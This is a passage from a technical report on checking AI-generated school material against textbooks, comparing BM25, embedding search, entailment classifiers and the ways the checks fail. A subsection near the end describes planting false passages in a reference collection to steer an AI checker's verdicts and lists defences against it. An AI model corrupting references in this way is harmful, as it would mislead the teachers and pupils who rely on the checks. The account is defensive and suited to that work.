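and adds up the results. The parts are as follows:

- IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. If a word occurs in *n* of the book's *N* passages, a common version is ln((*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 0.5)). In a book of 1,000 passages, a word found in 20 of them has a weight of 3.9, and a word found in 500 has a weight of 0.7.
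- *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The setting *k*, usually between 1.2 and 2, makes repetition count for less each time. With *k* at 1.5, three occurrences in a passage of average length count 1.67 times as much as one.
- *L* is the length of the passage and *A* is the average length. Long passages contain more words by chance, and the setting *b*, usually 0.75, corrects for that. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence counts only 0.69 times as much.

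The software drops common words such as "in" and "and", which leaves seven words in the biology statement. Suppose that in a book of 1,000 passages, "photosynthesis" occurs in 20 (weight 3.9), "dioxide" in 50 (3.0), "release" in 60 (2.8), "oxygen" in 80 (2.5), "carbon" in 90 (2.4), "take" in 100 (2.3) and "plants" in 150 (1.9). If both textbook sentences are passages of average length, everything in the formula except IDF equals 1. The photosynthesis passage contains all seven words and scores 18.8, while the respiration passage lacks only "photosynthesis" and scores 14.9.

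The search has found the right passage, but the score does not measure whether the statement is true. BM25 ignores word order, and the correct version of the sentence has the same seven words, so it also scores 18.8. If careless splitting had cut off "plants" and "photosynthesis", the two passages would have tied at 13.0.

### Searching by meaning

Word matching fails when the explanation and the textbook use different words. "Leaves absorb CO₂ in daylight" has no words in common with the photosynthesis passage, though it describes the same process. An embedding model handles this better, because it gives similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. Software usually compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

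(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The simplest list counts how often each word appears. The swapped statement and the photosynthesis passage contain the same seven words once each, so their similarity is 7 ÷ (√7 × √7) = 1. The respiration passage shares six of its seven words with the statement, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

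| Statement | BM25 score against the photosynthesis passage | Word-count similarity | What the passage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen during photosynthesis | 18.8 | 1.00 | Supports it |
| Plants take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide during photosynthesis | 18.8 | 1.00 | Contradicts it |

Real embedding models turn each text into hundreds of learned numbers (1,024 in TeachMateGPT's case), and word order affects those numbers, so the swapped sentence would probably score slightly below 1. But these models learn to give similar numbers to texts on the same subject, and the two sentences share both a subject and a vocabulary. A product that accepted any statement with a close match in the textbook would almost certainly accept the swapped sentence.

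Similarity is more useful for checking material against a curriculum. An entry such as "Describe the exchange of gases in photosynthesis" contains no fact about either gas, so it can neither support nor contradict the statement, but a close match suggests that the topic belongs in the course. Because a search always returns something, somebody has to decide how close a match must be by trying topics known to be on and off the syllabus. This cut-off isn't needed if the school turns the curriculum into coded rules.

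Many systems combine the two searches. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so the usual method uses only the rankings. Each passage gets 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each search, and the software adds the two. A passage that comes first in both lists gets 0.033, and one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other gets 0.031.

Faria and colleagues compared BM25, embeddings and a combination of the two on 16 requests for science questions. Their system rejects a request if the passages it finds contain too few of the requested concepts. It rejected 2 requests with the combination, 3 with BM25 alone and 5 with embeddings alone. They suggest that matching exact terms is especially useful when the textbook text comes from scans. The differences are slight in so small a sample, and the researchers didn't establish which rejections were justified.

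### How often search finds the right page

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, ran a larger test on a 628-page undergraduate mathematics textbook. They used GPT-4o-mini to write one question from each page. Two of the researchers, who had studied from the book, removed the unsuitable questions, leaving 477. The team tried five embedding models and BM25, and counted how often each returned the original page among its first one, three, five or ten results.

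| Search method | First result | First 3 | First 5 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 68.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| nv-embed-v2 | 58.5% | 84.3% | 91.2% | 96.4% |
| BM25 | 57.9% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 54.9% | 81.1% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| gte-large | 46.1% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 88.1% |
| multilingual-e5 | 45.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

BM25 uses no trained model, yet it beat two of the five embedding models at every depth. Elsewhere, the paper reports its first-result accuracy as 61.2%. The test probably overstated BM25's accuracy, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each question with the source page as input, and 72% of the words in the questions also appeared on their source pages. Explanations written for younger pupils would share fewer words with the book. The test also used questions, and accuracy might be higher or lower with statements.

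The researchers also tried GraphRAG, in which a language model extracts the book's concepts and links them into a searchable network. It found the right page for 91.4% of questions with OpenAI's o3-mini and 84.5% with GPT-4o-mini. All five embedding models beat the GPT-4o-mini version, though two had to return ten pages to do so. Chen and colleagues write that all five beat GraphRAG once they returned five or more pages, but their figures don't show this for the o3-mini version. GraphRAG also returned about 47,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with about 3,700 for five pages, so a judging step would have much more text to search for the relevant sentence.

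The first column is the least useful for checking. With the best model, a checker that read only the first result would have the wrong page for about 314 of every 1,000 statements. The right page would be missing for 42 statements if the checker read five pages, and for 6 if it read ten. But each extra page is another chance to find a misleading sentence like the one about respiration.

The best model's first result was wrong for 150 questions, and in 46% of these it was within two pages of the correct page. Chen and colleagues point out that a student would still find related material there. Such a result is less useful for checking a statement about a theorem, because the page before the theorem may contain nothing that confirms or contradicts the statement. Adding the neighbouring pages to each result would bring in the correct page in many of these cases.

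When the language model GPT-4o-mini re-ranked the best search model's first five pages, first-result accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.3%, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave page numbers that weren't in the list. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 version of the study, re-ranking slightly improved the accuracy of two weaker search models, from 58.5% to 58.9% and from 54.9% to 58.5%. All three ended up at about 59%, which suggests that this figure reflected how well GPT-4o-mini could pick the right page.

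### Deciding whether a passage agrees

An entailment classifier takes the statement and a passage as input and scores three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral, which means the passage neither confirms nor contradicts the statement. Developers start with a model that has already learned general language patterns, then train it on thousands of text pairs that people have labelled.

For each pair, the model produces three raw numbers. A standard calculation raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all three, so the scores add up to 100%. Suppose the model compares the swapped statement with the photosynthesis passage and produces 4.0 for contradiction, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for entailment. The scores are then about 96%, 3% and under 1%, and the software flags the statement.

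Training penalises the model for giving the correct label a low score. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that score, so if the correct label is contradiction, a score of 96% gives a penalty of 0.04 and a score of 10% gives 2.3. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalties.

The classifier can catch the swap because it takes word order into account and compares the two texts directly. It also relies on a convention, because in strict logic the textbook sentence does not rule out a plant taking in both gases at once. The people who label training pairs generally assume that the two texts describe the same event, and the classifier learns this convention from their labels.

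The respiration passage is harder to classify. It describes another process, so the correct label is neutral, but entailment classifiers have tended to mistake shared words for support. A school or publisher that plans to use such a classifier should first try it on sentences with swapped terms.

A score of 96% measures how strongly the classifier prefers one label for this pair of texts, not the chance that the statement is false. The score would be just as high if the textbook were wrong. It can be read as the probability that the label correctly describes whether the statement agrees with the textbook only if someone has checked that about 96 in 100 such verdicts are right on similar material.

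Tests outside education are a reason for caution about automated checking. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) trained four versions of DeBERTa, a model that reads text but does not write it, to check claims against evidence from Wikipedia. Each version had 406 million parameters and was trained on 16,000 examples. On 7,890 test claims, their average accuracy was 68.1%, compared with about 50% for answering "supported" every time.

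When Chen and Li switched to a search system that found complete evidence for 55.1% of claims instead of 43.2%, accuracy rose only to 70.1%. Their figures for the first system imply that the classifiers were right on about 75% of claims with complete evidence and 63% of the rest. For some of the rest, a different sentence may have been enough to judge the claim. But a classifier can also learn which kinds of claim tend to be false and judge them by their wording without checking the source.

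None of the four versions of the classifier answered "not enough information", although that was the correct answer for 501 claims. Textbooks leave out a great deal, and a classifier like this would still give a definite answer on claims they don't cover. In a separate case described by Chen and Li, a rule that forced some "not enough information" answers improved the average result across the three labels but lowered overall accuracy.

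These classifiers also accept only short inputs. Chen and Li's could take 512 tokens at a time, and TeachMateGPT's largest passages, at 3,600 characters, would be well over that limit even in English. Passage size therefore has to suit the classifier as well as the search.

A language model can do the same job from a prompt, with much more text in its input. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims, mostly about topics on Wikipedia or in the news. They first made the search easy by using small collections built from evidence people had already selected. A single search, combining BM25 with embeddings, found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

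Most of the remaining mistakes came after the search. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. The model abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but fixed rules overturned it because the rest of the reply did not support it.

One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". This prevented a false acceptance, but the checker still didn't report the error identified in the model's reasoning.

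More elaborate searching didn't solve this. Methods that had the model generate follow-up questions used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the test on full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, the accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. A textbook with a thousand passages is much closer in size to the small collections. A better judge would therefore probably help a school more than a more complicated search, as long as the search returns several passages.

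The team also found that the same model could give different verdicts on identical requests. A trained classifier normally gives the same scores every time, which helps if a publisher has to explain why it flagged a sentence.

A person can also make this decision instead of a model. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes software for researchers who use a language model to extract data from scientific papers. For each extracted value, the software uses BM25 to find the three most relevant paragraphs in the paper and puts the matching words in bold. A separate indicator shows how closely the value's spelling matches the source.

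A teacher could check the photosynthesis sentence in seconds with a display like this. The match indicator alone would be misleading, because every word in the swapped sentence appears in the textbook. The main drawback is that checking is slower when someone has to read the passages for every statement.

### Combining the verdicts

When several passages bear on a statement, the software needs a rule for combining them. Talaver and Vakaliuk have GPT-4o-mini label each passage and rate its source for credibility, with 1.0 for peer-reviewed work, 0.8 for Wikipedia and 0.6 for reputable news outlets. The certainty that a claim is wrong is then

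*C* ÷ (*S* + *C*)

where *C* is the total credibility of the contradicting passages and *S* is that of the supporting ones. Above 0.6, the system rewrites the paragraph using the contradicting evidence.

The biology example shows the weakness of adding up votes. Suppose both textbook passages have a credibility of 1.0, and the judge wrongly treats the respiration passage as support. The certainty is 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.5, and the swapped sentence passes. If the search also returns a Wikipedia article that contradicts the sentence, the certainty rises to 1.8 ÷ 2.8 = 0.64, and the system corrects it. The result depends on how many passages the search returns, even though the textbook alone could settle the question.

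A stricter rule would flag a statement if any passage contradicts it. That catches the swapped sentence, but a judge that confuses the two chapters would also flag the correct sentence, because it appears to contradict the respiration passage. The stricter rule makes sense for explanations that pupils will read on their own. If a teacher reviews every flag, too many incorrect ones could lead to careless reviewing. Neither rule needs a language model, and switching between them requires no retraining.

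In Talaver and Vakaliuk's system, a claim with no supporting or contradicting passages gets a certainty of zero and is not flagged. Anyone who treated unflagged claims as correct would then accept every claim the references don't mention. It is safer to report "not found in the textbook" as a third result and let a person decide. Even then, the software can't tell whether the textbook omits the subject or the search missed the page.

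Talaver and Vakaliuk report that the system processes about 3,000 pages of text for $0.50. They tested it on articles with altered facts but published no error rates.

### Trials on teaching material

Trained classifiers have had some use in education. In the 2025 Data4Good competition, teams had to judge whether AI-generated answers to educational questions were factual, given supporting context. *Building Trust in Educational AI through Factuality Verification* describes an entry from the Georgia Institute of Technology that treated the task as entailment and used a language model as an arbiter. The team found that retrieved passages helped only when the classifier had also been trained with them. An off-the-shelf classifier may therefore need retraining before it works well with a school's own textbook.

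*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest, but that contest used answers to research questions, which are very different from a school worksheet.

TeachMateGPT has the most detailed published results for checking against a school textbook, but they are easy to misread. After GPT-4o-mini writes a question, a verification step called SAVER compares it with the retrieved passages and scores how well they support the question, how relevant the question is to the teacher's request, and how likely it is to contain invented content. SAVER warns the teacher about questions with poor scores but does not change or remove them.

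The main result is a rise in faithfulness from 0.68 to 0.96. Both scores are ratings by another language model, GPT-4.1, of how fully the retrieved passages supported each question. GPT-4.1 came from the same company as the generator, and the two may be prone to some of the same errors.

The rise also reflects the whole system, because the 0.68 comes from a plain RAG program without TeachMateGPT's other features. When Faria and colleagues removed only SAVER, faithfulness was 0.79, which suggests that SAVER contributed 0.17. Removing any one of the four other components they tested also lowered the score, to between 0.81 and 0.86.

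Even the 0.17 difference is puzzling. If SAVER only adds warnings, the questions and their scores should be the same with or without it. The full system's score may have excluded questions that SAVER had flagged, but Faria and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Three practising science teachers also rated samples without knowing which version of the system had produced them. For overall usefulness, they gave the full system 4.8 out of 5, the version without SAVER 3.55 and plain RAG 2.0. These large differences don't depend on GPT-4.1's judgement. But the teachers rated classroom value in general, and the same puzzle about SAVER applies to their ratings.

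The results also don't show how many errors SAVER would catch. The researchers manually checked the opening scenarios of all 55 longer questions and a sample of 15 multiple-choice questions, and found no invented facts. That is a good result for the generator, but it left no factual errors in the audited material for SAVER to detect. A direct test would put known mistakes into the questions, such as swapped gases, and count how many SAVER flags.

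## When does checking against references fail?

A checker that catches every planted mistake still depends on its reference book, which may omit or misstate a point. Even when the book is right, the search can miss the relevant passage, or the judge can misread it.

| Failure | What the checker does with a sound statement | What it does with a wrong statement |
|---|---|---|
| The reference doesn't cover the point | Flags it, if the rules require support | Passes it, if the rules flag only contradictions |
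| The search misses the right passage | The same | The same |
| The judge misreads the passage | Flags it as a contradiction | Passes it as supported |
| The reference is simplified, out of date or wrong | Flags it for disagreeing with the book | Passes it if it repeats the book's error |
| Two references disagree | Passes or flags it, depending on which passage the search returns | The same |
| Someone has altered the collection | Flags it on the altered topics | Passes it on the altered topics |

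### The reference doesn't cover the point

Suppose an AI-written explanation of photosynthesis compares a leaf to a kitchen that runs on sunlight. It also claims that oak leaves photosynthesise twice as fast as maple leaves, which the model made up. The class textbook contains neither the comparison nor the claim.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) describes two rules a checker could follow. Under the closed-world assumption, it accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. Under the open-world assumption, it rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. The closed-world rule flags both the kitchen and the oak leaves, and the open-world rule passes both. Neither rule separates helpful comparisons from invented facts, because a claim the available evidence doesn't settle can still be true or false, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out.

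References often neither support nor contradict a claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another language model compare claims from them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia had no article for 43% of the subjects. Where it had one, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled.

Out of 1,000 such claims, a closed-world checker would flag about 317 as errors. Wikipedia would contradict only 12 of those, and nobody knows how many of the other 305 or so are false. The same articles look 68% accurate if unsettled claims count as errors, and about 98% accurate if unsettled claims are left out. A person rechecked 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 contradictions, so at least 9 of the 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong in that person's view.

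A textbook covers much less than Wikipedia, though classroom material also stays closer to its book. The sentences most likely to be marked unsupported are analogies and made-up examples, which teachers add because the book lacks them. If a generator rewrote every unsupported sentence, its explanations would become closer to the textbook's wording, which may be what confused the student.

A more sensible checker would treat each kind of sentence differently. Facts about the subject need support from the reference. Invented details in a word problem, such as the price of apples, don't need support, but the arithmetic has to be correct. For an analogy, someone has to consider where the comparison stops being accurate. Sorting the sentences usually takes a language model or a person, because searching for phrases such as "is like" and "imagine" would miss many analogies and invented examples.

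### Closer to the book is not always better

In an early study, people preferred answers that used a textbook loosely to answers that followed it closely. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, had GPT-3.5 answer 51 real questions from an online maths discussion board in three ways: without a textbook, with a textbook section to use if relevant, and with an instruction to refer to that section. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers. They liked the answers written with the optional section best, and ranked those written under the instruction to refer to it about level with those written without a textbook.

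Only a third of the retrieved sections were even partly relevant, but relevance didn't predict which answers people preferred, so poor search doesn't seem to explain their preferences. The raters didn't see the middle version as significantly closer to the book than the version written without it, so they must have liked the middle version for some other reason. No students took part, and the model is now very old.

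*Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) found a similar tension with newer models. Its test set, EduScopeQA, has 3,176 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote from novels, historical works, technical monographs and a microbiology textbook. The paper compared OpenAI's file search, which finds passages by embedding (vector retrieval), with two modes of GraphRAG, Microsoft's search over a network of concepts. Local mode searches around the concepts in the question, and Global mode combines summaries of the whole text.

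A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, compared the answers in pairs. The table gives win rates, with a tie counting as half a win, for questions that a single paragraph could answer:

| Subject | Accuracy: vector | Accuracy: Global | Help with learning: vector | Help with learning: Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 60% | 45% | 21% | 84% |
| History | 63% | 21% | 23% | 80% |
| Literature | 82% | 25% | 28% | 82% |
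| Science | 32% | 69% | 18% | 89% |

In three of the four subjects, the judge rated vector retrieval more accurate but Global's answers better for teaching. Global had the best or joint-best accuracy when questions covered a whole chapter or book. The judge may have favored longer answers, and nobody measured learning. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) warns that a system can score well on its own measure and still not improve learning if its search doesn't suit the way students ask questions. A high support score is therefore evidence about the facts in an explanation, but it doesn't show whether a thirteen-year-old will follow it.

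### The search misses the right passage

When the search misses a passage in the book, for example because the explanation uses different words, the result looks the same as if the book didn't cover the subject.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on four sets of claims. On biomedical claims written by experts, the best search method put 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results. On climate claims from social media, which contained slang and hashtags and required searching a far larger collection, the best result was 12%. Replacing the search results with evidence selected by people raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points.

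They also gave Claude Opus 4.8 small samples of two of the sets, with the same instructions each time:

| Evidence supplied | Real-world claims checked against web pages (63) | Climate claims from social media (55) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a word search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Evidence that people selected | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The model did worse with search results than with no evidence, but this result probably overstates the harm. If the passages are irrelevant, "not enough information" is a reasonable answer, yet the benchmark marks it wrong whenever the claim has a known verdict. In a school, that answer would take up some of a teacher's time but wouldn't mislead anyone. The selected evidence for the web claims may also be unusually helpful, because it consists of written answers that can reveal the fact-checker's conclusion.

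*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) found less damage when models answered questions using ordinary, imperfect search results. All 11 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 75% on each of three measures of robustness. One of these measures was how often a model answered at least as well with retrieved documents as without them. Scores were much lower for long answers, which are closer to classroom explanations.

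These results seem to conflict with Pavlíček and colleagues' finding that most errors came after the search, but that finding came from small collections built around the right evidence. When they switched to archived web pages, the collection held every cited page for only 39 of 99 claims, so no search could have found all the evidence for the rest. A single textbook is more like the small collections. In a test on school textbooks by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024, *Assessing the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in K-12 Educational Question Answering*), BM25 ranked the right passage first for 82.7% of questions and in the first five for 95.3%. The researchers had written the questions from the passages, which helps BM25 because it searches by matching words.

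Checking against references can fail when the support for a statement is split across two passages. One chapter might explain that insulin is a protein and another that the stomach digests proteins. Together they support the statement that swallowed insulin wouldn't work, but a checker that scores passages one at a time will find no support for it.

Software can help determine whether the book lacks a fact or the search failed to find it. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, by Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, proposes a filter that compares each question with the collection as a whole and stops those that fall outside it. A checker could do the same with statements and search again only when the book covers the topic. This would not identify every gap, because a book can have a chapter on photosynthesis and still omit the fact in question.

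### The judge misreads the passage

Suppose a textbook has the sentence "In 1928 Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, which kills bacteria", and a worksheet has the same sentence with "and viruses" added at the end. Only the addition is false. *When Verification Fails* reports that models of different families and sizes accept claims like this too readily because they check the most prominent part and neglect the rest. Older benchmarks didn't reveal this problem because each of their false claims depended on a single condition. Splitting the sentence into separate statements helps only if the software isolates "penicillin kills viruses".

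Rules that guard against misreading can also lower accuracy. On the web claims, the rules Pavlíček and colleagues used to overturn unsupported verdicts lowered accuracy by six points to 65%, slightly below the 66% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored. The model also changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims in a second run with identical requests.

Some apparent misreadings may be mistakes in the benchmark. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 errors, and both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. The two models agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but differences of a few points between systems' scores mean little.

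Good results in one field are also weak evidence of good results in another. One system, SANCTUARY, scored 0.70 out of 1 on the biomedical claims but 0.31 on the social-media climate claims. On those climate claims, a simple classifier that used only the claim's wording, without any evidence, scored 0.59. A school should ask a supplier for results on the kind of material the school uses.

### The reference is simplified, out of date or wrong

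A book for young children may teach, as a reasonable simplification, that you can't take a larger number from a smaller one. A checker using that book would wrongly flag "3 − 5 = −2" in a worksheet for older pupils, so the reference has to be written for the same age group as the worksheet.

Checking can also fail, less obviously, when a reference is worded too cautiously. Popular Science's *Many US students won't find accurate climate science in their textbooks* quotes a textbook passage in which rising temperatures "could" change weather patterns worldwide, and criticizes the wording because textbooks don't describe other phenomena so tentatively. A strict checker using that passage as its reference might reject the statement that rising temperatures do change weather patterns.

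Textbooks also contain plain mistakes. *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for errors in a 283-page Romanian computing textbook for upper-secondary students. The system reported 56 problems. An expert confirmed 35, called 13 debatable and rejected 8. The confirmed errors included a loop that used the wrong variable, and a search program that reported finding a value whether or not it was there.

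The audit found one confirmed error for every eight pages. The true rate could be higher, because nobody counted the errors the system missed. One book also can't represent textbooks in general. The audit relied on language models to find the errors, so a publisher who used it to correct a reference would bring back some of the dependence on these models that the reference was meant to avoid. The expert confirmed all 18 reports of invalid code but only 8 of the 18 reports that the book contradicted itself. In a history and social science textbook, the system also found misspelled names of Nobel laureates, but no expert validated its findings in that book.

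An error in a reference can make the checker wrong too. In one confirmed case, the computing textbook defined a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product. The correct definition is a number equal to the sum of its proper divisors, such as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The prime divisors of 28 are 2 and 7, which add up to 9 and multiply to 14, so a checker that followed the book would wrongly reject 28 as an example. It would also pass any worksheet that copied the book's definition.

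#### When the book and the model disagree

To test which source a model would follow, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) changed facts in school textbooks on physics, chemistry, biology, geography and history, and adjusted the surrounding text to fit. In one altered passage, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared. The resulting test, *KnowShiftQA*, has 3,005 multiple-choice questions and counts the altered fact as the right answer.

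In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4o with a combined search answered 97.1% of the questions correctly from the original books and 73.7% from the altered ones. Accuracy fell by 22 to 27 points across the four systems tested. The model sometimes gave the answer it had learned in training instead of the one in the altered book. Failed searches probably also contributed, because GPT-4o could then answer correctly from memory only if the book was the original.

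Jain and colleagues used the same altered textbooks to compare vector and graph retrieval, and told the models to trust the book over their training. GraphRAG's Local mode was the most accurate on the three longest books (146,000 to 258,000 words). On the two books with fewer than 80,000 words, vector retrieval did about as well or slightly better. Every system scored highly when given only the relevant passage.

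GraphRAG's extra accuracy required more time and computation. Preparing a whole book took about 18 minutes and 2,000 calls to a language model, compared with six seconds for vector retrieval. A school would prepare each edition only once, but Local mode then took 36 seconds per question instead of 5. At that speed, 1,000 checks in a row would take about ten hours instead of an hour and a half.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested the effect of bad references more broadly. They had Claude 3 Haiku turn exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, then damage each article in four ways at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 multiple-choice questions under each condition. The figures for damaged articles below are averages over the three levels:

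| Articles supplied | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer given as fact | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction added | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numbers mistyped | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
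| Content replaced with filler | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |

The five models scored almost the same with correct articles. When the articles contained a false answer, every model scored lower than it did without articles, and Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model's score without articles poorly predicted how well it resisted false ones, as Qwen and Opus show. With the wrong-answer articles, severity changed each model's score by at most three points.

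The experiment shows that false answers do serious damage, but it doesn't show that irrelevant text is harmless. Llama scored 42% with no articles and 94% with supposedly uninformative filler articles, so the filler must often have still contained the answer. The mistyped articles also kept the correct answer, by design. The articles were unusually persuasive, since each restated an exam question with its answer, and the prompt included no instruction to question them.

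Both tests measured how well models answer questions from sources. A separate checker instead takes a finished statement and decides whether the passage agrees with it. If the passage is wrong, a perfect checker will approve statements that repeat the error and flag correct ones. Neither table of results shows how accurate such a checker would be. Opus often resisted false articles, which is right when answering questions but wrong when checking whether a statement agrees with the passage.

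The tests suggest that when a language model checks whether two texts agree, what it learned in training can override the reference passage. The model could then accept a correct statement that a bad textbook contradicts, or reject a statement that follows a new syllabus because it learned the old one. A small entailment classifier has less stored knowledge and would probably follow the book more closely, whether the book is right or wrong, though neither study tested one. Neither kind of checker offers much protection if the generator wrote from the same faulty book, because the statement and the passage will agree.

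### Two references disagree

Two correct references can appear to contradict each other because they follow different conventions. For example, a list's first element can be number 1 in the programming language Pascal but is always number 0 in C, so textbooks on the two languages appear to disagree. Cristescu and colleagues had to give their system rules to stop it flagging such differences. The system also flagged a real disagreement over a history textbook's claim that the Yalta Declaration played no part in Soviet policy towards Romania, which historians elsewhere generally dispute.

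Automated checkers are bad at recognising conflicting evidence. Two of the benchmarks used by Usmanova and colleagues have a label for it, and no system scored above 0.22 out of 1 on that label, while random guessing scored about 0.13. The scores are low partly because the label covers claims that use evidence selectively as well as sources that disagree.

A school can decide in advance which reference to follow when two disagree, for example by ranking the exam board's syllabus above the textbook and the textbook above an encyclopedia. This works for notation and definitions, but in history it would hide a disagreement that students may need to learn about, so it is better to show the teacher both passages.

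### Someone has altered the collection

A false passage in the references does the same damage whether someone added it by accident or on purpose. The publisher's staff, the company that runs the software, and any teacher with permission to upload notes can all add one. If the checker also searches Wikipedia or the open web, almost anyone can add one.

A large reference collection offers little protection against false passages. A checker reads only the few passages that its search ranks highest, so a handful of false ones can decide its verdict on a topic even when the collection contains thousands of sound ones. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which planted passages succeeded more than 90% of the time. Routine testing may miss the problem, because a checker that is wrong about only one topic still has a high average score.

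One defence is for the publisher to sign each version of the book digitally, so that software can detect any change to the file. Every correction then needs a new release. A signature shows who issued the text but not whether it is correct, so the wrong definition of a perfect number would still have passed this check. The software splits the book into passages after checking the signature, so the school also has to protect the processed copy.

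Restricting who can edit the collection and having a second person approve each change protect against careless and malicious edits. But these controls slow down corrections and make it harder for teachers to add their own material. They also fail if someone steals an editor's password.

The third defence is to require agreement between independent sources, so that one altered book can't determine the result alone. This reduces coverage. If two books each cover 70% of the statements in a batch, and their gaps are unrelated, only 49% of the statements are covered by both. Real textbooks overlap more than that because they follow the same syllabus, but they may also contain the same copied mistake.

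## What can written rules and computation check?

A program can find some faults without consulting a textbook. It can detect a missing full stop, a correct option that is twice as long as the others, or a calculation that gives 150 ÷ 2 as 148. These checks give the same result every time, and anyone can see the reason for it. But somebody has to express each fault as an exact rule or calculation, and some of the most damaging faults are hard to express that way.

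### A curriculum rewritten as code

In September 2023 England's Department for Education commissioned the AI company Faculty to build a trial tool for Year 4 literacy (ages eight and nine). *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), the technical report on the project, describes how the tool finds mistakes in a pupil's writing, links them to the National Curriculum, and drafts feedback and worksheets. The same steps could also be applied to a worksheet that a language model wrote.

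The first step uses LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It gives each word a grammatical category and compares the text with a list of spelling and grammar rules. It easily catches "enviroment" but struggles with "Their going to the park", because every word is spelled correctly. If LanguageTool suggests several corrections, such as "cakes" and "cats" for "caks", a GPT model chooses one. The tool then applies the corrections and sends the text to GPT-4, which looks for remaining mistakes.

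Each mistake then needs a label from the curriculum. Faculty rewrote part of the curriculum as short records in code, each with an error type, school year, description and examples. The record for contractions belongs to Year 2 and includes "willn't" with its correction, "won't". The report lists 14 of these records, covering Years 1 to 4. A lookup table and handwritten rules match LanguageTool's findings to the records where they can, and a GPT model labels the rest.

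Faculty also tried putting the full curriculum in the prompt in its original wording. GPT often couldn't match a mistake to any part of it, and its matches were almost always wrong or inconsistent. This cost about seven times as much as using the coded version.

Retrieval was cheaper, but the passages it returned often had nothing to do with the pupil's mistakes. The curriculum describes skills and rarely contains the particular mistake a child has made, so the search matched the subject of the essay instead. For example, a story about a creaking "dore" on a dark landing shares almost no words with a rule about irregular spellings. Checking facts is different, because a worksheet and a textbook passage on photosynthesis have the same subject. The report itself recommends retrieval for checking whether a pupil has answered a question correctly.

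### Where the 92% came from

Faculty tested the tool on 47 sentences with one error each. An error counted as found only if the tool located it exactly and gave it the right curriculum label.

| Stage of development | Accuracy in the report's timeline | Found | Noticed, but wrong label or place | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageTool alone | 33% | 12 (26%) | 14 | 21 |
| GPT added to look for errors | 67% | 30 (64%) | 15 | 2 |
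| Better rules for matching errors to the curriculum | 85% | 38 (81%) | 7 | 2 |
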